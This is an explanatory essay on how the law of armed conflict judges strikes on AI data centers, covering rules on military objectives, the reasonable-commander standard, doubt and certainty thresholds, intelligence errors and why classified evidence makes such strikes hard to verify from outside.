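# Verifying Strikes on AI Data Centers When the Evidence Is Classified

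## How strikes are judged and why secrecy makes them hard to check

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, lets belligerents attack military objectives and forbids them to attack civilian objects. A commercial data center can be either, depending on what its machines are doing, and attackers usually keep secret why they judged it to be one or the other. On 8 October 2026, after drones had set fire to a data center of the Russian technology company Yandex in the town of Sasovo, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine told reporters that Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centers and that Ukraine had responded. "I cannot disclose all the details," he added. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported the remark in *They struck our data centers, so we responded* (2026).

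Nobody outside the Ukrainian government could test that explanation, because he disclosed a motive but withheld the details that could show whether the target was lawful. The motive has no bearing on that question. Ukraine and Russia have both accepted a treaty that forbids attacks on civilian objects even as reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back to lawful conduct. Russia's earlier strikes therefore gave Ukraine no right to hit the Sasovo site if it was a civilian object, and Ukraine did not need them as a reason if it was a military objective.

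### The rules on targets

An attack must satisfy three rules, which a primer by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out in order: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction comes first because a strike that fails it is unlawful even if it satisfies the other two. It requires belligerents to direct attacks only at military objectives, and every object that is not a military objective is a civilian object.

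Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective in two parts. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it, in whole or in part, must also offer the attacker a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An attacker has to establish both and may not infer one from the other, according to *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, an explainer in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The advantage must be military, so economic loss or pressure on the enemy to negotiate does not count.

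An object's nature is what it inherently is, so a warplane is a military objective even in its hangar. Location covers objects such as a bridge on the enemy's supply route. Use is what an object does for the enemy's forces now, and purpose is what the enemy intends to do with it later. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, points out that a data center's buildings and service systems are unlikely to qualify by nature unless they form an integral part of military infrastructure. Arguments about commercial sites therefore depend on use and purpose, which a passer-by cannot see.

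People often call a facility with civilian and military users "dual-use," but the term has no legal effect. A power plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all its output goes to homes. The attacker has to assess each object separately, so a finding about one warehouse or data center does not apply to the company's other sites. An object regains its civilian status when the military use ends and nobody has good grounds to expect it to resume.

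Civilian users matter again under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must forecast both the harm and the advantage. For a data center, the forecast has to include foreseeable effects elsewhere, such as injury to patients when a medical service goes down. Lawyers agree that mere inconvenience does not count, so being locked out of a banking app for a day would not count unless it led to something like hunger.

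Feasible precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They include choosing the weapon and the hour, giving a warning where possible, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The defending side must also do what it feasibly can to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping military data out of buildings that run hospitals' systems.

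Not every belligerent has accepted the treaty. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 and never ratified, and Israel did not sign. Custom alone, meaning state practice that states accept as law, therefore governs the exchange of strikes that began in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a missile hit a bank's data center in Tehran. (US or Israeli forces "apparently" fired the missile, in the wording of an article published by Georgia Tech, so in that case even the attacker's identity was an inference.)

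For most purposes the difference is small. *Military objectives*, a reference page by NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE), records that the definition of a military objective is also customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The relevant exception is reprisals. The United States disputes that customary law forbids them against civilian objects, and the ICRC has not claimed a complete customary ban. Even so, a state relying on customary law would have to demand that the violations stop, exhaust other means, give warning, keep the response proportionate and take the decision at a very senior level. Just Security's explainer finds that the tit-for-tat strikes between Iran and its enemies have not met those conditions.

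Whether a state was entitled to use force in the first place is a separate question, governed by a body of law called *jus ad bellum*. Its main texts are Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense. The law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a state defending itself against invasion can still commit an unlawful strike, and an invader can strike a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves aside whether Iran had any right to strike the Emirates and Bahrain and considers only the targets. Public argument about these strikes tends to treat who started the conflict as if it settled whether a particular strike was lawful.

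### The attacker's knowledge

Outsiders face two problems in checking a strike. The first is that the law judges an attack by what the attacker reasonably believed beforehand. According to the ICRC, the commander weighs the intelligence and information available when launching the attack. The explainer on civilian infrastructure gives a similar test for an object's purpose. The evidence of the enemy's plans must be good enough for a reasonable commander, on the information reasonably available, to conclude that the object will be put to military use. An attacker who relied sensibly on good intelligence may therefore have acted lawfully even if investigators later find that the intelligence was wrong.

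Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to the analysis of those attacks, an attacker has to establish that role before the strike. On this reasoning, later proof that an army had been renting half the servers would not justify an attack launched to find out.

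The record of what the attacker believed is secret. It consists of intercepted communications, satellite and drone imagery, informants' reports and, increasingly, the output of AI decision support, which is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for human decision-makers. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that such systems helped US forces identify, locate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Governments have ordinary reasons for withholding this material. Publishing an intercept shows the enemy which line to stop using, and publishing an informant's report may get the informant killed. But the same secrecy protects an attacker who had no evidence, and to outsiders that attacker looks the same as one who has evidence and withholds it for these reasons.

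On 18 July 2026, Ukrainian drones reportedly struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight employees. The warehouses looked like civilian objects, but Zelensky then said that they supplied sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment. According to the explainer, they were contributing to military action at the time of the strike if they were regularly passing such parts to military users, but remained civilian if they merely stocked off-the-shelf electronics that an army might one day buy. The warehouses could have held the same goods in either case. Whether Zelensky's claim was accurate depends, in the explainer's words, on "the quality of the intelligence and the reasonableness of relying on it". The public did not have the intelligence and could not judge whether relying on it was reasonable.

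An outsider has to find out what the building was doing and what the attacker knew about it. Evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other. Proof that the site held military servers makes the attacker's claim more believable, but it doesn't show that the attacker knew about them. The attacker may also have acted reasonably even if investigators find nothing military, although that finding would make its claim suspect.

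### Who wants to check, and what they can see

Most people harmed by a strike on a data center are far from the building. After the Iranian attacks, people in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps. *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, reports that after the October strikes on Yandex, outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Someone whose glucose monitor failed has evidence of civilian harm, which matters for proportionality, but no evidence about whether the data center was a military objective.

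Journalists can usually establish where and when a strike happened. At Sasovo, NASA's fire-monitoring maps showed a blaze at the site shortly after 2 a.m., and a company statement confirmed a drone attack. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* compared how Russian news agencies carried that statement and found that Interfax had printed it almost word for word but replaced "drone attack" with "incident." Journalists could not establish the intended target. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said it was unclear whether the attackers meant to hit the plant, the data center or both.

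Researchers can add measurements from the open internet. DIESL examined which organizations' web domains rely on Yandex services and found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains appeared to depend on the company directly. Such measurements help estimate who a strike might affect, but they can't show what any of those organizations, or an army, was computing at a given time.

Allied governments may see more, since they share intelligence and can ask in private. In 2024 Celeste Wallander, then a US assistant secretary of defense, told a House committee that the United States had raised the targeting of critical infrastructure with Ukraine. An ally that receives an answer generally has to keep it secret too. Courts depend on what the parties file or can be made to produce. A government may refuse to produce material, or may offer it only as closed evidence, which a judge or cleared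 reviewer can read but the other party or the public cannot. The public sees only what the others decide to release.

That leaves the facility's owner, who ought to be the best witness. Owners know about damage but disclose it slowly and in part. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power at its Gulf sites (The Intercept, 2026). On the day of the Sasovo fire, Yandex could not yet tell whether it could restore the equipment and had not said whether the fire had damaged the two supercomputers there (Cyprus Mail, *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored*, 2026). It is harder to establish whether a customer was working for an army, and because of how data centers operate, the owner may not know.

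### How a shared data center works

The Lieber Institute's article divides a data center into the buildings with their support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Only the data and applications provide much evidence of military use, and they can't be seen in a photograph or floor plan.

A commercial cloud provider rents out its machines. Software divides a physical server into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers, so unrelated customers can share the same hardware, and one site may serve a huge number of them. In its discussion of the Gulf strikes, Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that a 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million webpages.

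Customers can also keep copies elsewhere. Amazon advised its customers in the Gulf to back up critical data and shift their operations to other regions. Yandex's cloud business later said that it could not restore 2.84% of customer data after the strikes, and that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Copies affect the legal assessment because destroying one of several gives the attacker less military advantage, and that advantage has to outweigh the civilian harm. They also affect the evidence, because a workload (a computing job such as training a model or storing files) can move to another site within hours, so last month's proof of where an army's data was stored may be out of date.

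The law can change a building's use just as quickly. On 2 November 2026 Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring privately owned data centers in Russia to reserve 10% of their capacity, which authorities can requisition within 24 hours. Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports the decree and describes the reserve as being for "Russian information resources," which could mean a tax database or something else.

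AI involves two kinds of work, training a model and running it. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through many processors, often for weeks. Running it means using the finished model to answer a question or label an image. The finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy to other sites. Past training at a site therefore does not make it a military objective under the analysis of the Amazon strikes, which requires present or planned use. The analysis also suggests that if any army was using the Gulf centers, it was more likely running AI than storing data, because delay matters in fast operations and computers closer to the fighting respond sooner. The analysis stresses that it does not establish whether any army was using them.

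A data center's owner can see only part of this. It knows the name on the contract and measures what it bills for, such as processors, hours, storage and traffic. The customer installs its own software and may encrypt its files with keys that the owner does not hold. Training a model to recognize tumors in scans may produce usage records similar to those from training one to recognize tanks. The named customer may be a supplier several steps removed from the ministry that wants the result. Even if the customer is openly military, that does not establish that a particular building is a military target. The object attacked must itself serve the military, and work under a contract with Amazon may be done in any of many places. An owner that does know how its building is used has reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality clauses and the risk of identifying the building as a target.

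Owners do sometimes learn enough to act. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from its Azure cloud. The Israeli military had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure and run an OpenAI language model there. The servers were in the Netherlands, and an observer outside the building would have had no reason to connect it with the Israeli military.

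## What the law requires an attacker to know

An attacker has to find out from a distance what a data center is computing for its customers, which even the owner may not know. The law judges the attacker's decision by the reasonable-commander standard, which lawyers often trace to a case about a retreating army.

### General Rendulic and the burning of Finnmark

In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic was leading a German army out of Finland into northern Norway with Soviet troops in pursuit. In mid-October Germany recalled his four best mountain divisions, which cut his strength by about half. He knew the Soviets had ships and could land behind him, but extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he knew little about their intentions. His troops removed most of the population of Finnmark province and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports. The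 Soviets did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages case and gave judgment on 19 February 1948, according to the official record, *The Hostage Case*. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the evidence could well show that the destruction was unnecessary. They still acquitted Rendulic of it, because they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time." In the same passage, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), they asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment."

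The rest of the judgment counts against reading those words to mean that a sincere general cannot commit this crime. The judges examined the facts that supported Rendulic's fear, including the Soviet ships and the gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark, which showed that his troops had prepared for an attack. They also rejected the defendants' view that military necessity was for the defendants to determine. In the part on occupied territory, they held that a commander who receives inadequate reports must demand better ones. If he fails to, he "is in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence."

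That last ruling concerned generals who claimed not to know about killings in areas they governed, so it applies to targeting only by analogy. The Finnmark charge concerned property that an army destroyed as it left, so it was not about targeting in the modern sense either. But the case shows that a court can examine what a commander believed. This tribunal sat for 117 days and had in evidence the reports sent to some of the generals' headquarters. Outsiders almost never have such reports while a war is going on.

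### The duty to look

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) highlights the ICRC's 1987 commentary on this article. According to the commentary, commanders cannot be expected to know every target personally, but even slight doubt obliges them to call for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

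"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time. Blank (2025) explains in *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark* that what is feasible depends on the attacker's resources. It may not be feasible to send a surveillance drone to check a target if another operation needs the drone more. But if an attacker has a drone that can watch the target for days, using it to verify the target is feasible. Blank quotes the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who calls the standards "subjective, not objective" for this reason. Canada's military manual calls the test objective, based on whether the commander did what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. The two descriptions are compatible because the attacker's means affect how much checking is required, but the attacker doesn't decide whether it did enough.

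When they joined Protocol I, Germany, Italy, Spain, Egypt and other states declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of their assessment of the information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time." The United Kingdom made the same declaration in 1998. These declarations protect commanders from being judged in hindsight. The word "reasonably" limits that protection, because a file that a commander could have asked for and didn't was still reasonably available. Blank quotes Austria's declaration, which instead refers to information "actually available." On its own, that wording might excuse a commander who never asked, but Austria is still bound by the duty to verify in Article 57.

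In December 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges imagined a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made sensible use of the information at hand, and asked whether that person could have expected too many civilian casualties. Because this person is in the attacker's circumstances, facts that emerged only later don't count. But the person is also well informed, so an attacker can't benefit from leaving reports unread.

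The tribunal held that, to show a target was unlawful, the prosecutor must prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This rule was for a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof, and it concerned people rather than buildings.

Readers disagree about whether the United States accepts the objective half of the test. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* requires decisions in "good faith," and Voss reports that some readers take this to be entirely subjective. But the manual also says that what is reasonable in assessing a target depends on the circumstances, which suggests that sincerity is not enough. The British manual is clearer. A commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews it and concludes in good faith that the target is military does not automatically violate the principle of distinction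 if the target turns out to be civilian.

### Four combinations of belief and fact

An attacker's belief can be reasonable or unreasonable, and true or false. The table applies each combination to an imaginary data center that the attacker thinks is running an army's targeting software. It covers only the choice of target, and the attacker would also have to satisfy the rule of proportionality.

| | The building was serving the army | The building was civilian |
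| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reasonable belief:** several independent sources agree, and analysts checked them the night before | The attacker chose a lawful target and verified it. | The army had moved its software that morning. The attacker made a mistake but normally committed no violation. |
| **Unreasonable belief:** one report, a year old, which nobody checked | The report happened to be right. The attacker hit a military objective but breached its duty to verify. | The report was wrong. The attacker hit a civilian object and has no reasonable mistake to plead. |

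The tribunal put Rendulic in the top right-hand box. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) gives an example for the bottom right, an Israeli strike in November 2019 that killed a family of eight at Deir al-Balah in Gaza. The Israeli military had at some point listed the site as infrastructure of the armed group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nobody then reviewed whether the group still used it or checked the area for civilians before the strike, although a family of herders had long been living there in shacks. Israeli officials called the strike an innocent mistake, but Lubin considers it professional negligence.

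Iran would fall in the bottom left-hand box if its forces hit the Amazon sites to find out what they were for, as state television said, and the sites later proved to be serving an army. It is hard to place real strikes in the top left box with confidence, because attackers seldom release the evidence needed to do so.

An inspector can at best establish which column a strike belongs in by examining the ruins. To determine the row, the inspector also needs to know what information the attacker had and what else it could have obtained.

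### Doubt

Attackers usually have some evidence that a target is a military objective and some that it is not. Article 52(3) of Protocol I covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes," such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Commercial data centers are not on the list of examples, but the list is open-ended and most such centers do mainly civilian work. The wording covers doubt about an object's current use but not about its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that doubt can also bar an attack on other objects of uncertain status, especially where the case for attacking depends on use or purpose. Their argument would apply to doubt about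 a claim that an army was about to move into a data center.

The article does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Read literally, any doubt would trigger it, but Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite doubt. The diplomats who drafted the protocol did not settle the question. They debated an exception for areas where troops were in contact with the enemy, and some argued that soldiers would not respect the presumption without it.

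Later texts agree on a minimum, which is that speculation is never enough. Above that minimum they diverge:

- The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial," and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.
- The experts who wrote a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare would forbid an attack on a normally civilian object if there is reasonable doubt.
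- The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, could not agree whether customary law contains a presumption for objects at all. They agreed only that an attacker needs reasonable grounds to conclude that a normally civilian object is in military use.

Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense denied in its manual that the presumption was customary law, a view that Schmitt and Schauss thought mistaken. That month it rewrote § 5.4.3.2 to say that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives (quoted in Schmitt 2024, *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*). The department calls this presumption the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment.

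Under the revised text, an American commander with no information about a data center has to treat it as civilian. The rule is less clear when the commander has a little information, because the text does not specify how strongly that information has to "indicate" military use, and the department's own example is a case with no information at all.

### How sure is sure enough

The standard of certainty is how sure an attacker must be before a strike that the target is a military objective, whereas the standard of proof is how convinced a court must be afterwards. US forces have long used the phrase "reasonable certainty," and Israel used it to describe its practice in the 2014 war in Gaza. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a stricter standard for strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active fighting, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians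 would be hurt. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty for avoiding civilian harm.

Both administrations presented these standards as policy that went beyond the law. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* disputes that. It argues that the certainty the law requires varies with the circumstances, and may sometimes be close to near certainty. A senior commander who has good intelligence, weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no troops in danger would act unreasonably by settling for less. A soldier under fire needs much less certainty. According to the article, this analysis may not fit large-scale, high-tempo fighting.

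Schmitt and Schauss also think the required certainty depends on context, but they object to calling the test a threshold. They argue that terms such as "positive identification," which the US military defines as reasonable certainty, suggest a fixed level of certainty that the law does not set. They express their own approach as formulas to show how the considerations depend on one another, but decline to assign numbers.

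Other scholars have proposed more definite standards. Geoffrey Corn borrows from the US law on police searches, which requires better evidence for a greater intrusion. He would accept reasonable suspicion for ordinary military targets but require probable cause for objects normally in civilian use. For civilians who take part in the fighting, he would require a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. For unconventional targets far from any battlefield, he would require something like clear and convincing proof. Adil Haque, writing about attacks on people, argues that the evidence that a person is a lawful target must at least clearly outweigh the evidence against and be solid enough to support a belief. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with the risk to civilians and falls with the military risk of sparing a real enemy.

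The same level of confidence can be enough for one target and too little for another, because the harm from a mistake varies. A simple calculation illustrates this, though no treaty or court prescribes it. Let *p* be the probability that an object is military, *H* the harm done by attacking it if it is civilian, and *M* the harm suffered by sparing it if it is military. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H* from attacking and *p* × *M* from sparing it. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*).

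Suppose first that an unstaffed container of computers stands near the front. Analysts estimate a 70% chance that it is guiding drones against the attacker's troops. Otherwise, it belongs to a telephone company. The next drones are due within the hour. A mistaken attack would destroy some equipment, so *H* is 2. Mistakenly holding back could get soldiers killed, so *M* is 3. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, so a 70% chance is enough to attack.

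The second target is a commercial data center that has a night shift and stores the records of several hospitals. Analysts think there is a 70% chance that an army is training a model there for use next year. This example assumes that such training would make the building a military objective. A mistaken attack would be very harmful, so *H* is 9. The building will still be there in a month, so waiting would do little harm and *M* is 1. The threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, well above the analysts' 70%. The expected harm is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7, from attacking and 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, from holding back. Article 57 requires the commander to use the extra time to look further, and the commander could reconsider if new information raised the probability to 95%.

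The calculation also shows why weighing consequences cannot be the whole test. That test alone would allow an attack on the container at a 45% chance that it is a military target, when it is probably civilian, and if *M* were large enough it would allow an attack on a hunch. Haque's minimum would rule out both attacks. The ban on speculation would rule out the attack on a hunch, but perhaps not the one at 45%. Corn's scheme gives a different result again, because it requires only probable cause, a lower standard than "more likely than not", which a 70% chance would probably satisfy for both targets. Lawyers who had the attacker's entire file could therefore still disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient.

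Most strikes on large data centers should fall toward the demanding end of the scale, because the buildings do not move and attackers can plan for days or weeks. An attacker could justify urgency by arguing that the workload can move within hours, but only if it had recent evidence of what was running there.

### When the intelligence is wrong

Voss points out that a figure like the 70% in the example almost always comes from intelligence analysts. Each kind of source they use has weaknesses. A satellite photograph records one moment and cannot show the inside of a building. An intercepted conversation shows what the speaker believes, which may be false. Informants need checking, and an enemy can plant material in public sources. Analysts therefore combine several kinds of source and look for agreement, although agreement means little if all the reports trace back to one informant.

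Commanders can also misread what analysts tell them. US intelligence agencies' common rules for expressing uncertainty separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the assessment, but analysts sometimes mix up the two. Under these rules, "likely" includes events with a 55% chance, which Voss thinks may surprise some commanders. A commander told with high confidence that a data center is "likely" in military use might reasonably think the case much stronger than that, even though an analyst can be highly confident that the odds are only slightly better than even. Voss also describes a habit among analysts of treating uncertain evidence as either wholly true or wholly false, which makes the final assessment sound firmer than the evidence allows.

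On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State attacker and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The team tracking the car he was driving had told the officer with authority to order the strike that they were "beyond reasonably certain" it matched the threat. That certainty was the result of an error. The US Air Force's inspector general later concluded that the team had misinterpreted the intelligence, partly through confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

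An agency's error counts as the commander's if the commander had reason to notice it. In 2019 a US strike at Baghuz in Syria killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the source. Local allies had given assurances that no civilians were in the area, American troops on the ground had seen none, and drone video had shown none. A four-star general reviewed the case and found that the ground commander had relied on inaccurate data "through no fault of his own." A commander who acted on a single old report without asking how old it was would probably be at fault. Voss argues that commanders must understand enough about intelligence to ask such questions.

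Lubin objects that this approach can leave nobody responsible. The commander has an excuse because he trusted the intelligence agency, and the law of armed conflict has almost no rules on how the agency should do its work. Lubin proposes holding states to the standard of a "reasonable intelligence agency." A state whose agency was negligent would owe compensation to the victims even if the commander had acted reasonably. The state would not be liable for errors caused by a lack of money, staff or sources.

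One of Lubin's cases is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. None of the databases that officers used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. An officer who consulted them could seem to have done his job, but Lubin's standard would also require examining why the databases were wrong. Lubin proposes this standard as a new duty, which existing law does not impose.

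AI decision support makes it harder for an attacker to verify a target. Lubin borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an algorithm that is hard to explain, used within an operation that is already secret. The ICRC's commentary calls for "a serious check" of the accuracy of information about a target, which a commander can hardly make without being able to find out why the software marked a building as military.

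### Judging from outside

Military lawyers often complain that human rights groups, journalists and courts infer violations from damage. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, writes that civilian deaths alone do not prove that an attacker aimed at civilians or attacked indiscriminately, and that rocket fire that destroys housing is not always indiscriminate, let alone a war crime. He distinguishes how armed forces apply the law before and during operations from how outside reviewers apply it afterwards. He thinks the two are diverging and that, if they diverge too far, soldiers will lose confidence in the law and accountability will suffer.

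Critics of inferring intent from an attack's effects usually cite the ICTY's trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* (Townley, 2017) reports that the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 meters from a lawful target as unlawful attacks. They inferred criminal intent from the 4.5% of attacks that failed this test. Lawyers with military experience protested that the judges had convicted a commander on the effects of his artillery without establishing what he knew or intended. The appeals chamber overturned the convictions in 2012.

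Other scholars worry more about attackers who escape scrutiny. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a school of thought, among lawyers who advise on preparing for large-scale wars, that favors institutional discretion and operational speed over external scrutiny. She writes that these lawyers want to interpret the law so that it restricts commanders less, not to reject it. Lubin thinks that militaries move too easily from calling an error unintentional to calling it unavoidable, and then to defending it. Armed forces can also be poor judges of their own strikes. Townley cites complaints that US investigators rarely interviewed witnesses or survivors, who may know things that no drone recorded.

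Townley takes a position between the two. He accepts that outsiders usually cannot tell what an attacker was aiming at without classified data. But he warns that if only governments can apply the rules, the public will turn to cruder ones, such as bans on whole classes of weapons or judgments based only on the damage.

Nasu is right that damage does not prove a violation, but it can be good reason to demand an explanation. Outsiders can also apply part of the reasonable-commander test without secret files. They can often establish whether an attacker had time to plan, whether its troops were in immediate danger and what surveillance equipment it had. They can check whether public records showed that the building housed a hospital's systems. If an attacker had weeks to prepare and ignored something anyone could have looked up, that is some evidence of carelessness, even if the target file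 is never released. The file might contain stronger evidence to the contrary, so a confident verdict usually requires seeing it.

The targeting rules in Articles 52 and 57 of Protocol I don't require a state to release that file or to explain its choice of target to the public, before or after the attack. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council, but such a report justifies the resort to force and need not give reasons for hitting a particular building. Under the new duty Lubin proposes, documentation and transparency would be among the factors used to decide whether an agency had been negligent.

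A state can therefore comply with the targeting rules without telling the public why it attacked, and any reason it gives may not be the one it acted on. Immediately after the Deir al-Balah strike, an Israeli military spokesperson said the target had been a named commander of Islamic Jihad's rocket squadrons. Israeli intelligence had never heard of such a man, and the claim appears to have come from unreliable social media posts.

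## Which facts make an AI data center a lawful target

Before asking whether a commander's belief was reasonable, one has to know what the belief had to be about. For a data center, the two-part definition of a military objective and the rule of proportionality raise four questions of fact:

- Does an enemy military user run workloads at this site?
- Do those workloads contribute to military action?
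- Would destroying this site bring a definite military advantage, given any copies elsewhere?
- Which civilian services depend on it, and what would happen to people if those services stopped?

### Finding the military user

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a publicly reported US military contract for cloud services, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. But Amazon alone has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Opinio Juris, so the attacker still has to find out which ones are used for the contract.

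Reports suggested that US forces kept using Claude Code, an Anthropic AI product, during their operations against Iran. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, so Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes presumes that Claude Code ran in Amazon data centers. No public report placed that computing in the Gulf. US storage rules make a Gulf location less likely, because cloud contractors must keep government data inside the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an authorized official approves another location. An exception may have applied without the public knowing.

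The army's administrators know where they placed a workload, and the cloud provider knows which of its buildings hosts each customer's machines. An attacker might learn the location from an informant, intercepted communications or access to a network. A capable intelligence service could do this, but it would have to keep checking because the workload can move.

### Four uses of AI

If the attacker has found a military user, showing that the work contributes to military action is usually easier. The threshold is fairly low, according to the same analysis. Processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI all meet it. A personnel database for park rangers or other civilian government employees who do nothing for military capability would not. With AI, whether the work meets the threshold also depends on what stage it has reached.

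An army that runs a targeting or intelligence model at a site is using the site for military action. Even Opinio Juris, which takes a strict view of strikes on data centers, accepts that processing targeting data there may make the site a military objective. The attacker needs evidence that the model was running at that site around the time of the attack. The attacker may notice that the enemy has started finding targets faster, but that doesn't show where the model is running.

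Training or updating a military model for future use also counts, as running one does, according to Just Security's analysis. The military advantage of a strike is harder to establish when the model is still in training. The US *Law of War Manual* requires the advantage to be concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. Stopping a training run that would deliver a working model next month could meet that test. If the model is a year away, the advantage depends on whether the war lasts that long, whether the model would have worked and whether its developers saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. The customer training the model knows most of this, but the data center's owner may not, so the attacker probably needs a source close to the customer.

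A data center is not a lawful target merely because it trained a model that the army already uses, since the army can run the finished model elsewhere. It can be one if the army is retraining the model there or plans to. So an attacker who has an accurate report that the site trained the enemy's targeting model must still find out whether retraining is under way or planned there.

A company may also be training a general commercial model that an army might buy later. The reasoning in Just Security's explainer on civilian infrastructure implies that the data center remains civilian, because it resembles a Wildberries warehouse that merely stocks electronics. If the developer already sends every new version to an army, the data center is more like a warehouse that regularly passes parts to military users. The attacker would still have to show that losing the next version would hurt the army,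 which may manage well enough with the current one. Public announcements can show that the army is a customer, but they seldom show how much it depends on the product.

The United States takes a broader view and counts objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to fight as military objectives, including oil exports that pay for the war. A government could try to extend this "war-sustaining" argument to a commercial AI data center that earns large export revenues. According to the explainer, most states and commentators reject the argument because it could justify attacking nearly any productive business.

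### The dispute over purpose

Lawyers disagree about what evidence an attacker needs to treat a site that no army uses yet as a military objective by purpose.

In the Lieber Institute's July 2026 article, Ronald Alcala and Nasu take a broad view of which data centers are lawful targets. They point out that states have long treated some infrastructure, such as oil refineries, as a legitimate target because of its design or latent military potential. For data centers, they argue that ownership of the computing equipment, or a contract providing for its military use, can be enough to indicate the enemy's intent. They add that servers with specific capabilities that could serve a military interest might also be lawful targets, even if privately owned. Their example is El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US government laboratory. It is a poor example of latent potential because it already supports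 simulations for the US nuclear stockpile.

The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare is stricter. It requires a contribution that is "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative," as quoted in Just Security's analysis. The analysis itself treats a site with no current military use as protected unless the enemy would almost certainly put it to such use later. Just Security's explainer requires good evidence of the enemy's plans and rules out "mere capacity for conversion to military use" as sufficient.

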